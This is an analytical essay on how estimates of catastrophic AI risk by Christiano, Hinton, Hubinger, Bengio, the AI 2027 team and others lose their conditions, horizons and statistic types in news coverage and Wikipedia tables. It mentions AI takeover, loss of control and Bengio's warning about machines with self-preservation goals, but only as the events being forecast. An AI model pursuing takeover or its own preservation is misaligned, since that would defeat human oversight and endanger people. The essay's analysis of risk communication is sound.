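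The formula above is still valid, since it is a theorem of probability, and it gives the right answer as long as the conditional probabilities are right and every step is necessary. Carlsmith wrote each premise in conditional form and added an appendix on the pitfalls of arguments with many steps, so he knew about the danger. It is harder to tell whether he fully imagined each condition being met. His third and fifth premises are linked like the steps in the invented example, because if safe systems turn out to be hard to build, unsafe ones will probably be hard to correct as well.

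*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which a forecaster inflates a probability by listing many separate routes to the same event. Ten independent routes to catastrophe at 5% each give a total risk of about 40%, while ten at 1% each give about 10%. Few people can tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk by intuition, so a long list of possible dangers can mislead as badly as a long list of steps that must all happen before a catastrophe.

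The number of premises doesn't show that Carlsmith's 5% was too low. He later raised the figure, as the critics would have predicted, but he could have done so for other reasons. To judge the objection, a reader needs the premises and the probability of each one, not just the final percentage.

### Christiano's several figures

In 2023 Paul Christiano quoted some probabilities on a podcast, then published a longer list to correct people's misinterpretations. He thought listeners were confusing dying with having a bad future, and dying from AI itself with dying soon afterwards from something else. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

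| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| – by AI systems that humans build | 15% |
| – later, by AI that those systems build | 7% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
| – because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

The outcomes overlap, so the rows can't be added together. The 46% consists of 22% for takeover, 9% for deaths without a takeover, and 15% for other lasting failures, such as a permanent dystopia. Scenarios in which most humans die account for only 20 of those 46 percentage points. In the scenarios that make up the other 26, most people survive into a bad future.

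Press reports said Christiano put the chance of "doom" at 50%. The rounding is fine because he warned that his numbers change from day to day, that he might say 33%, 50% or 66% depending on when someone asks, and that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure. But "doom" suggests death, and the essay that listed his 50% as a risk of extinction more than doubled his figure for the death of most humans. Business Insider's 10% to 20% for a takeover that kills most humans is consistent with the 11% on his list.

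People who follow the subject closely were confused too. One reader, who put the chance of an irreversibly bad future at 80% to 90%, had thought Christiano's estimate was closer to 20% than 50%. After seeing the list, the reader realized that they disagreed less than it had seemed.

The 46% covers the ten years after someone builds powerful AI, so turning it into a forecast for 2040 also requires an estimate of when that will happen.

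All the figures allow for the efforts people will make to prevent disaster. When a commenter asked about a world without such efforts, Christiano raised his estimate of a takeover by AI systems that humans build from 15% to about 50%, although he doubted that "no effort" has a clear meaning. A writer could therefore accurately quote him as giving 50% either to a bad future despite our efforts or to an AI takeover if nobody tries to prevent one. Someone who took the 15% as his estimate for a world without such efforts would understate his view by a factor of three.

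### AI 2027 and its three kinds of year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about the next few years of AI, in which AI systems automate coding in 2027, then speed up AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of the year. It has two endings: a "race" ending, in which AI wipes out humanity around 2030, and a "slowdown" ending, in which things go better. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had worked at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Vice President JD Vance read the story, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

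The year in the title of AI 2027 is when its story takes place. A story needs definite dates even if its writers are unsure of them, and AI 2027 introduces its story as "one of many possible futures". That year was also the team's mode, the single year in which they thought the milestone was most likely to arrive. It was not their median, the date by which they thought the milestone had a 50% chance of having arrived, and the two can be far apart.

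| Year of arrival | Probability | Probability by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 15% | 38% |
| 2029 | 12% | 50% |
| 2030 | 10% | 60% |
| Later or never | 40% | – |

This forecaster's most likely year for the milestone is 2027, but she gives that year only an 18% chance, and her median is the end of 2029. When a forecast is spread over decades, even the most likely year can be unlikely, although the phrase "most likely year" sounds like a confident prediction.

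In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained at the launch that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the project. They kept the story in 2027 because he still considered that the most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". The others, including Alexander, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

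Anyone who read the blog could learn this on the first day, but the team didn't add a note about the mode and the medians to the website itself until November 2025, more than seven months later. By then many people had come across the forecast through its title. Interviewing Kokotajlo on the podcast Interesting Times, Ross Douthat said the forecast suggested that by 2027 "some kind of machine god may be with us". The paraphrase is vivid, but "may" keeps the uncertainty, and Douthat mentioned that the result could be either a utopia or a threat to everyone's life.

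### How reporters covered the revisions

At the end of December 2025 the team, by then called the AI Futures Project, released a new forecasting model with later dates. Several news outlets then reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the end of the world.

Inc.'s *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) opens by claiming that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. He had made no such prediction. *AI 2027* describes one possible future, and even in its worse ending humanity survives until about 2030. The article then says that Kokotajlo now expects superintelligence in 2034 but doesn't know "if and when AI will destroy humanity", which implies that he previously thought he knew. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) likewise has a subheading about a "Doomsayer" who "Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's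 End", although the dates that had changed were for advances in AI.

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* is more careful. It describes 2027 as "the most likely year" and human extinction as one outcome of the story. It also quotes Kokotajlo's remark that the team's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". But it compares 2027 with a "revised prediction" of 2034 for superintelligence and describes the change as a delay of about three years, without explaining why the two dates are seven years apart.

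AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the apparent seven-year delay in the forecast came partly from switching to a different statistic and a different person. The 2027 date was Kokotajlo's mode, the year he considered most likely, while the new date was what the model produced when every input had its median value. Those inputs came from his colleague Eli Lifland, who had later timelines and whose settings the model's website displayed by default.

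Running a model with median inputs may not produce the median date. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project has two consecutive stages, each equally likely to take one, two or nine years. The median for each stage is two years, so a run with median inputs takes four years. But the median total across the nine equally likely combinations is ten years, because five of them include at least one nine-year stage.

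Comparing medians with medians gives a much smaller change. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

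Between the launch and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Kokotajlo's had moved much further before that, from around 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022.

The forecasters accept part of the blame. They call comparing a mode with a model output "wrong, but tricky", because they had not prominently displayed their old medians or their new mode. They have since changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first. In the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they say they wrote to the general contact address of each publication. One replied and denied that its article had any errors.

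The mistake was still appearing in October 2026, when Voss (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 in January. Neither year was a correct median for that revision, although 2027 had been his median until early 2025. The sentence presents the mode and the model output as medians, and readers would have no reason to suspect the error.

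By the time an October headline described AGI as pushed back, Kokotajlo's latest revisions had moved his dates earlier. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved them slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

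Reports of a delay also blurred the difference between a story and a forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the story with what had happened and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The team had described the story as faster than about four in five of the futures they considered, so they expected progress to fall somewhat behind it, even though the gap could look like a failed prediction.

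The forecast changed sharply in November 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the expected arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. At that point, an AI company would rather have its research done by AI alone than by the best human team working without AI. Just that August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The main reason for the change was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. The update also gives AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

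This time the forecasters oversimplified their own message. The post's full title includes the phrase "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but in the text they write that the AI researcher will "likely" arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The condition is important because they urge companies in the same post to pause or slow down, and the forecast would no longer apply if that happened. "After all" also suggests that the team had originally predicted 2027 and then backed down, a misunderstanding it had spent much of January trying to correct.

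### Which assumptions survived

Accounts of the four works preserved years and percentages best. At worst, they changed Ord's 100 years to "this century", and almost all accounts of AI 2027 mention the year. They often left out what kind of statistic a figure was. The Independent kept "most likely year" but compared it with a different kind of statistic, and Voss called both dates medians.

The predicted events tended to become deadlier as the estimates were retold. A list of Christiano's views substituted extinction for a bad future that most people survive, and a forecast about AI milestones became a date for the end of the world. In both cases, the new event was easier to picture than the original.

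Assumptions about how people will respond are especially easy to lose, because neither the number nor the name of the event reflects them. Readers can't tell from "5% by 2070" that Carlsmith had allowed for product recalls and bans, or from "50%" whether Christiano was assuming that people would try to prevent a takeover. His September 2026 warning about superintelligence put its condition in the same sentence as the prediction, so a reporter would have to remove it deliberately.

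Publishing an assumption somewhere did not ensure that the press would repeat it. AlterNet could fit "existential catastrophe within 100 years" into its headline because the phrase is short and belongs next to the number. The AI 2027 team put its most quotable date in the title and its medians in a blog post, and reporters quoted the title.

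## Hinton's and Amodei's spoken figures, and the tables that list them

Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei gave their best-known estimates aloud, usually in reply to an interviewer, so no book or paper defines the event and period each estimate covers. Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic. Journalists and Wikipedia editors have copied their numbers into lists, next to figures from people who were answering different questions.

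### What Hinton said from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Occasion | Figure | Event | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | CBS | none | AI wipes out humanity | none |
| December 2023 | The New York Times | 10% if AI is not "strongly regulated" | "doom" | 30 years |
| June 2024 | METR question session | over 50% (own impression); 10–20% (allowing for others' views) | existential threat | none |
| December 2024 | BBC Radio 4 | 10–20% | human extinction | 30 years |
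| April 2025 | CBS | 10–20% | AI takes control from humans | none |
| July 2025 | AI for Good summit | about 20% | AI kills everyone | 20 years |
| 2025 | Ai4 conference | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | none |
| September 2026 | BBC Newsnight | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| October 2026 | The Guardian | 10–20% | human extinction | coming decades |

In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked Hinton to put a number on the chance of AI "just wiping out humanity". According to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he laughed and said it was somewhere between 0 and 100 percent, adding only that it was "not inconceivable". Articles that quoted only those two words left out that he had just declined to give a figure. He left Google that spring, and by December he was giving a figure of 10%, with a time horizon and a condition.

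Hinton gave his most informative answer in June 2024, when he took questions at the evaluation group METR. He said he thought the risk was more than 50%, but that he doesn't say so "because there are other people who think it's less". Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he thought 10% to 20% was plausible. This is King's distinction between an inside view and a settled figure, and Hinton's inside view is at least two and a half times his settled figure.

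Either of Hinton's figures is fair to quote with its label. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Soares's book, quotes only "more than 50 percent". It correctly introduces this as a personal estimate, but omits the lower figure that Hinton went on to give and was more willing to defend. News reports usually omit the higher figure and present 10% to 20% as simply what Hinton thinks.

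Adjusted figures also distort counts of how many experts agree. Suppose three researchers privately put a risk at 60%, 20% and 10% (invented numbers), and each then publishes the average of the three. A list would show three experts agreeing on 30%, although none reached that number by their own reasoning. Hinton's public figure has some of this problem, because in the April 2025 interview that TechSpot reported, he gave his 10% to 20% as a point of agreement with Elon Musk. The two men's entries in a list may therefore not be independent evidence.

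Hinton's 10% figure from 2023 assumed that governments would not regulate AI strongly, while the 10–20% he gave the BBC in December 2024 apparently did not depend on that assumption. The Consumers' Association of Penang's *‘Godfather of AI’ Demands Strict Regulations* presents regulation as Hinton's remedy, because only regulation can force big companies to do more safety research. If in 2023 he had put the risk at 2% with strong regulation, and thought such regulation as likely as not (both numbers are invented), his overall figure would have been 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2%, or 6%. On those numbers his estimate rose from 6% to 10–20%, a larger increase than a comparison with the original 10% suggests.

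Hinton gave the same range for two different events. In April 2025 the event was AI taking control, which some or all people might survive, and at the Ai4 conference it was AI wiping out humanity. His range is probably too rough to separate the two, though someone who thought a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone could consistently give both the same probability. Hinton also thinks the danger depends on how companies behave. Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, reports his view that a profit-driven race may be speeding it up, but Hinton gave no separate figure for a slower, more careful world.

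At the AI for Good summit, interviewer Nicholas Thompson supplied the number, based on Hinton's earlier public comments. He asked whether Hinton saw roughly a 20% chance of "something catastrophic happening to humanity" within 20 years. "More or less, yes," Hinton replied, adding that such numbers are "all just gut feelings". In the BBC interview seven months earlier, Hinton had given a range with 20% as its upper end, and a period ten years longer. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), the two then discussed Hinton's favourite comparison, in which AI is a tiger cub that may kill its owner when it grows up. Thompson wondered whether the tiger would devour everyone in the room or 20% of them, and they settled on a 20% chance that it devours everyone. Within a few lines, the outcome had changed from a catastrophe to the death of every human,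 though Digital Watch's own summary went back to "catastrophic harm".

Digital Watch's article on the Ai4 speech, *Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could destroy humanity*, gives the full range in the text but only "a 20 per cent chance" in the line under the headline. Its first sentence also describes AI wiping out humanity "if its growth is unchecked". The article doesn't make clear whether that phrase is a condition on the estimate or just a manner of speaking.

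### "Not an unreasonable estimate"

On 9 September 2026 the BBC's Newsnight asked Hinton about Evan Hubinger's claim that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. According to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026), he answered, "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," and added, "But nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate." The article's earlier statement that he had endorsed "over a 10% probability" turns his qualified acceptance of 10% into a claim that the risk is higher.

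Hinton still considers some estimates unreasonable. He also said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026). He explained that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it is perhaps ten or less.

So the 10% figures from 2023 and 2026 reflect different levels of alarm. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean a 27% chance over 30 years (1 − 0.9³). The risk would probably vary from year to year, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how much a shorter horizon matters when the percentage stays the same.

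Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that month that Hinton's number is not based on science or research. Hinton replied in a Guardian interview in October. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he said he was not predicting anything, only using the number to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He said nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning.

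This is a reasonable use of a rough number, though it doesn't fully answer Huang. The car comparison works because 10% is much higher than the chance of an accident that people accept every day when they get into a car. Hinton therefore needs his figure to be roughly right, even if he doesn't call it a prediction. He doesn't need to distinguish 10% from 20%, and readers have no reason to attach meaning to the difference.

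Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes both halves of the Newsnight answer and asks what a sensible estimate would look like. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's method is to define an event that anyone can check, set a deadline and wait. This doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to check. Tetlock is now involved in a project in which AI systems also forecast smaller disasters, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. People can observe these disasters, which may provide clues about the larger risks. The AI systems estimate a less than 5% chance that AI will kill around a billion people by 2050.

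That figure conflicts with Hinton's 10% chance of AI killing all humans by 2036. His event is deadlier and sooner, so the AI forecasters would have to put it below 5% too. A reader can tell that they disagree about the risk, not about definitions, because both figures come with an event and a date.

### Amodei and Musk

Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% dates from 2023. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes the event he was estimating as "a catastrophic outcome", a wider category than extinction. In September 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean extinction or a disaster that most people survive. A year later, Axios repeated the remark directly after Hinton's estimate for human extinction and Musk's 20%, and many readers will have assumed that all three men meant the same outcome.

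Wikipedia presented both of Amodei's figures as a p(doom). The August 2025 copy of its *P(doom)* article cites The New York Times and a tweet by the podcaster Liron Shapira, who applied the label himself when he wrote "Dario Amodei's P(doom) is 10–25%". By November 2026 the table had a column for dates, and Amodei's entry paired the 10–25% range with the date of the Axios interview, in which he had said 25%. A reader using the table to track his views would conclude that he gave a range in 2025.

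Musk's entry changed from 10–20% in a copy from the spring of 2025 to "c. 10–30%" in the August copy, though both cite the same 2024 Business Insider article, whose headline mentions "a 20% chance AI destroys humanity". The entry later went back to 10–20%, and Musk may not have changed his mind at any point.

### How Bengio reached 20%

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun, described his figure to Australia's ABC News in 2023 as "around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". He had worked it out from several inputs. One was a 50% probability that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade. Another was a probability of more than 50% that, in that case, AI or people would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying the two gives:

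P(human-level AI) × P(large-scale harm|human-level AI) > 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The product is more than 25%, so something else must have lowered Bengio's answer to 20%, perhaps the chance that such an attack would fail. The calculation covers both deliberate misuse by people and AI acting on its own. Bengio has since emphasised the second danger, and Fortune quotes his warning that machines with "their own preservation goals" would be like a competitor to humanity.

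A reader who knows the inputs can update the estimate, which isn't possible with the bare 20%. For example, someone who now considers human-level AI by 2033 almost certain can replace the first 0.5 with a number close to 1, which roughly doubles the result.

In August 2025 Wikipedia listed Bengio at 50%, citing the same ABC article, with a footnote that still described the two inputs. Perhaps an editor mistook one of those inputs, either the probability of human-level AI or the probability of doom if it arrives, for Bengio's overall probability of doom. By November 2026 the entry was 20% again.

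### Different questions in one column

Some entries in these lists barely count as estimates of catastrophe. Wikipedia's August 2025 table lists the computer scientist Richard Sutton at 0%, but according to a footnote, he does not consider human extinction necessarily bad. His 0% reflects a value judgement, and he could think extinction quite likely. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is also listed at 0% in the same column.

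Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, is listed at 10–90%. According to the wording on If Anyone Builds It, an interviewer offered this range as his own guess and Leike said he would probably give it too. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is listed at about 5–50%, from a written interview in 2011. He was talking about the period "within a year of something like human level AI", so the figure is conditional, and he added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. When dates were added to Wikipedia's table, Legg's estimate was dated 23 May 2025, the day an editor had looked up the interview, which made a 14-year-old remark seem recent.

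If Anyone Builds It avoids some of these problems by quoting sentences instead of listing numbers. It gives Christiano's figures for mass death and for an irreversibly damaged future separately, whereas Wikipedia's 2025 tables had a single 50%. It also quotes the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna's guess of about 20% along with the question, which shows that the guess was about her own death from AI before 2100. This is not an estimate of extinction risk, because she could die in a disaster that most people survive.

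### The footnote that disappeared

In 2024 and early 2025, the table in Wikipedia's *P(doom)* article had a footnote that began "Conditional on A.I. not being 'strongly regulated'" and gave a period of 30 years. In the spring 2025 copy, the footnote is attached to Hinton's entry, which reads "10% to >50%" and cites the 2023 New York Times article and the recording of the METR session.

That entry was already misleading because it combined Hinton's conditional 10% from 2023 with his personal impression from 2024, as if he had given one very wide range. The footnote seemed to apply to the whole range, but his answer at METR mentioned neither regulation nor 30 years.

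By August an editor had rewritten the entry as "10-20% (all-things-considered); >50% (independent impression)", with METR as the only source. The New York Times reference and the footnote were gone. The copies include no reason, but the most likely one is that the footnote described a figure no longer in the table. If so, removing it was correct, since it would have attached a condition to numbers that never had one. The new entry explains the difference between Hinton's two figures far better than the old one did, but it gives no time horizon and doesn't mention that he had once made his estimate depend on what governments do.

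*If Anyone Builds It* objects to p(doom) figures on similar grounds. A footnote calls a single probability "defeatist" and recommends giving several, each for a different response by society. One person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. If the public mistakes the second view for the first, people may give up on precautions that would have worked. Hinton's 10% was for a world without strong regulation. A second figure, for a world with strong regulation, would have shown how much he thought regulation could help.

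### What the tables are still good for

The entries in the column refer to different events and periods, so it makes no sense to average them or rank people by them. The people listed are there because they are well known and have given a number, so they are not a sample of AI researchers. Small differences, such as Musk's 20% against Ord's 10%, may exist only because each person was answering a different question.

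Very large differences are more informative. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is listed at less than 0.01%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Different choices of event or time horizon can't plausibly explain that gap, so the table is good evidence that prominent researchers deeply disagree. It also shows that several people who build AI, including Amodei, have publicly put the chance of disaster at 10% or more.

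The references in the tables are more useful than the numbers. Hinton's leads to a recording in which he explains why he gives the public a lower figure than the one he believes, and Bengio's leads to the inputs a reader needs to update Bengio's estimate.

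## Evan Hubinger's post of September 2026

Hinton and Amodei gave their estimates in conversation, but Evan Hubinger wrote his in one sentence of a short post on X. Many reporters quoted that sentence exactly but changed the date, the figure or the assumptions when they restated it in a headline or summary.

### The thread and the reply

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first stage of training an AI model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself.

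In the third post, Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives tone this down in public. In the fourth, Coxon explained that Anthropic keeps going because it expects nobody else to act responsibly. According to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Coxon said in the fifth post that a private company should not be the one to launch the "endgame", and in the sixth suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable.

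Hubinger replied less than an hour and a half after the third post and attached it to his reply. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows Coxon's words directly under his. Hubinger called Coxon correct and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He gave his personal estimate as ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but still had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

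Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) quotes a BBC report that includes another remark Hubinger made on X. He called the risk from existing models "low" and said he worried that AI might soon improve itself until it became an existential threat. This remark clarifies which AI he had in mind, but it isn't in the post that gives the percentage.

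Hubinger based the remark on Anthropic's own risk report, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). This was probably the August report described in The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. That report rated the risk low partly because the models were unlikely to be capable enough to cause a catastrophe. This reason doesn't apply to more capable models, so Hubinger could call today's risk low and put the ten-year risk above 10% without contradicting himself.

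State of AI complains that most headlines left out the remark about current models. Headlines have little room for it, but an article that omits it may lead readers to think Hubinger was talking about the chatbot they already use.

### What the post left open

Hubinger's post is more precise than most of the entries in Wikipedia's table because he specifies an event, a minimum probability and a period. In the AI newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert gave him credit for writing "kill all humans" when others say "existential risk" and mean very different things. Lambert also thinks, however, that estimating the chance of annihilation is useless.

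Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, was vaguer that day. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) asks which outcomes are as bad as extinction, a fair question that Marks didn't answer in his post. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) ended the quotation before the brackets, which made the warning clearer than Marks's original.

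Some of the later confusion began with Hubinger's post, because he gives his estimate without stating any condition. The sentence about the missing plan comes straight after the estimate, and a reader could take it as the reason for the number or as an assumption behind it. He doesn't say whether he expects governments to intervene, companies to slow down or researchers to find a plan in time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of good safeguards, which would cut the risk to 1%. If 10% is the overall risk, the risk without safeguards must be 19%, because 0.5 × 19% + 0.5 × 1% = 10%. If 10% is the risk without safeguards, the overall risk is only 5.5%. The first reading is the natural one because the figure has no stated condition, but Hubinger could have said which he meant in a few words.

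Hubinger's wording also contains a smaller ambiguity. "It is >10%" refers back to "AI could kill all humans", and both CBS News and the BBC kept "could" after the percentage. Taken literally, a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone means a 10% chance that AI will be able to, and an AI with that ability might never use it. Hubinger almost certainly meant the chance that AI will kill everyone, and most readers seem to have understood him that way.

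### What the reports changed

Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept both the minimum and the ten-year timeframe in its headline. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* kept them in its text and explained that the figure was Hubinger's personal estimate, "not a company forecast". But it reported that Anthropic "is not on a path" to a solution, which is more definite than Hubinger's "not clearly on track".

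Maxwell's headline left out "more than", and the article opened with a 10% chance "without proper safeguards". That phrase isn't in Hubinger's post, though Maxwell may have inferred it from Hubinger's sentence about the missing plan. It turns an overall estimate into a conditional one and makes Hubinger sound less worried than he is, since his wording puts the risk above 10% even after allowing for any safeguards he expects. The article quotes the post correctly further down.

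*Anthropicov raziskovalec vidi 10-odstotno možnost, da nas bo umetna inteligenca pogubila* (2026), an article in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, also reduced "more than 10%" to 10%, but its opening paragraph mentioned the low risk from current models. The radio station 650 KENI's headline, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026), replaced the ten years with "soon" and left out the probability. An Axios explainer on how AI might kill everyone reported that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance", a phrase that would also describe a one-in-a-million chance.

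Two writers changed the deadline: paddo, in the summary of an article that quotes the post correctly, and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*.

| Version | Event | Figure | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | AI kills all humans | more than 10% | next decade | none |
| Tom's Hardware, headline | AI "could kill all humans" | more than 10% | next 10 years | none |
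| The Next Web, text | human extinction | better than one in 10 | a decade | none |
| Maxwell, first sentence | AI could "kill all humans" | 10% | "in the future" | "without proper safeguards" |
| Monitor, opening | AI kills all humans | 10% | next decade | none |
| Axios, explainer | AI kills off humanity | "non-zero" | next decade | none |
| 650 KENI, headline | AI could "kill all humans" | none | "soon" | none |
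| paddo, summary | extinction | over 10% | this decade | none |
| Shendruk, text | AI destroys us | more than 10% | by 2030 | none |

Fox Business gave McGreevy's article a second title, which browsers display as "Senior Anthropic official admits AI extinction risk is greater than 10 percent". This title omits the ten-year timeframe, and "admits" makes a personal estimate sound like a fact that Anthropic had been hiding.

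Nolan pointed out that Hubinger's figure was close to the 10% median for the question about losing control in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. The comparison is misleading because the survey question also covered disempowerment and had no time limit. Someone who gives extinction more than a 10% chance within ten years should normally give the survey's broader event an even higher probability.

### Two deadlines in one screenshot

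Hubinger's "next decade" ends in September 2036. Coxon's "end of the decade" most naturally means around 2030, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) labels 2030 as its own interpretation. Neither man gave a probability for 2030.

Some reports merged the two claims, as Chen's headline did. Shendruk quoted "within the next decade" but a few lines later described the estimate as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". paddo's summary said "over 10% this decade". State of AI dropped only the word "next", but the resulting phrase, "within the decade", can mean either period.

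The layout of Hubinger's post probably contributed. It opened by calling Coxon correct, and anyone who saw it also saw Coxon's deadline underneath. In Zeteo's copies, Hubinger's post has 40.2 million views and Coxon's post giving the deadline has 24.1 million, so many people may have first seen the deadline under Hubinger's number.

If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. The merged version more than doubles that. The yearly risk is unlikely to be constant, because Hubinger is worried about a kind of AI that does not exist yet. That makes it even harder to work out a figure for 2030 from his post.

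Other reports mixed Coxon's and Hubinger's words without creating a false forecast. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) attributes the warning that AI "could destroy humans this decade" to Coxon, Hubinger and Marks. That wording blurs three different periods, but it gives no probability, and the article goes on to quote each post. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* combined Coxon's "kill us all" with Hubinger's longer period. This introduces no error, because anything that could happen by 2030 could also happen within ten years.

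*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) is a response to Coxon's CNN interview by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. Its headline ends with "by 2030" but has no percentage, so it is not another merger.

Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that in the most aggressive scenarios things could be out of control by the end of 2027. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), he gave the BBC a worst case of two years, or six months to a year in a scenario with swarms of AI agents. These are worst cases, so we can't infer from them when he thinks a catastrophe is most likely.

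### Christiano's "if"

Paul Christiano warned that week about losing control of superintelligence. Unlike Hubinger in his post, he stated his assumption with an explicit "if", and Axios included the condition when it quoted him.

*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), published in Semafor, includes Christiano among the pioneers in its headline. The line that accompanies the article quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That is disempowerment, which Christiano's 2023 list kept separate from mass death. Reporters who quoted his sentence kept the "if", but the headline still changed the event from loss of control to extinction.

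Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises a November podcast interview in which Christiano put the chance of superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government" within a year at one in three, "absent any slowing down". The episode's title, "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government", omits both the probability and the condition. The word "can" is accurate, however, and important, because Christiano was estimating the chance that such an AI will exist. "A one in three chance that AI overthrows the government" would be a different and much more alarming forecast.

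According to the same summary, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Multiplying one third by one half would not give the chance of disaster, because researchers might combine several approaches. Christiano also hopes that AI systems will find a solution themselves.

### Alarm, and doubts about the number

Fortune (2026) counted the episode as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated resignation or mass statement from the leading AI companies since 2023. Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, against about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. paddo thinks the difference was that people still working at the companies agreed with Coxon, and Hubinger added a number. Lambert gives more weight to the year's AI incidents and to how easily a simple story about fear spreads, though both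 explanations could be right.

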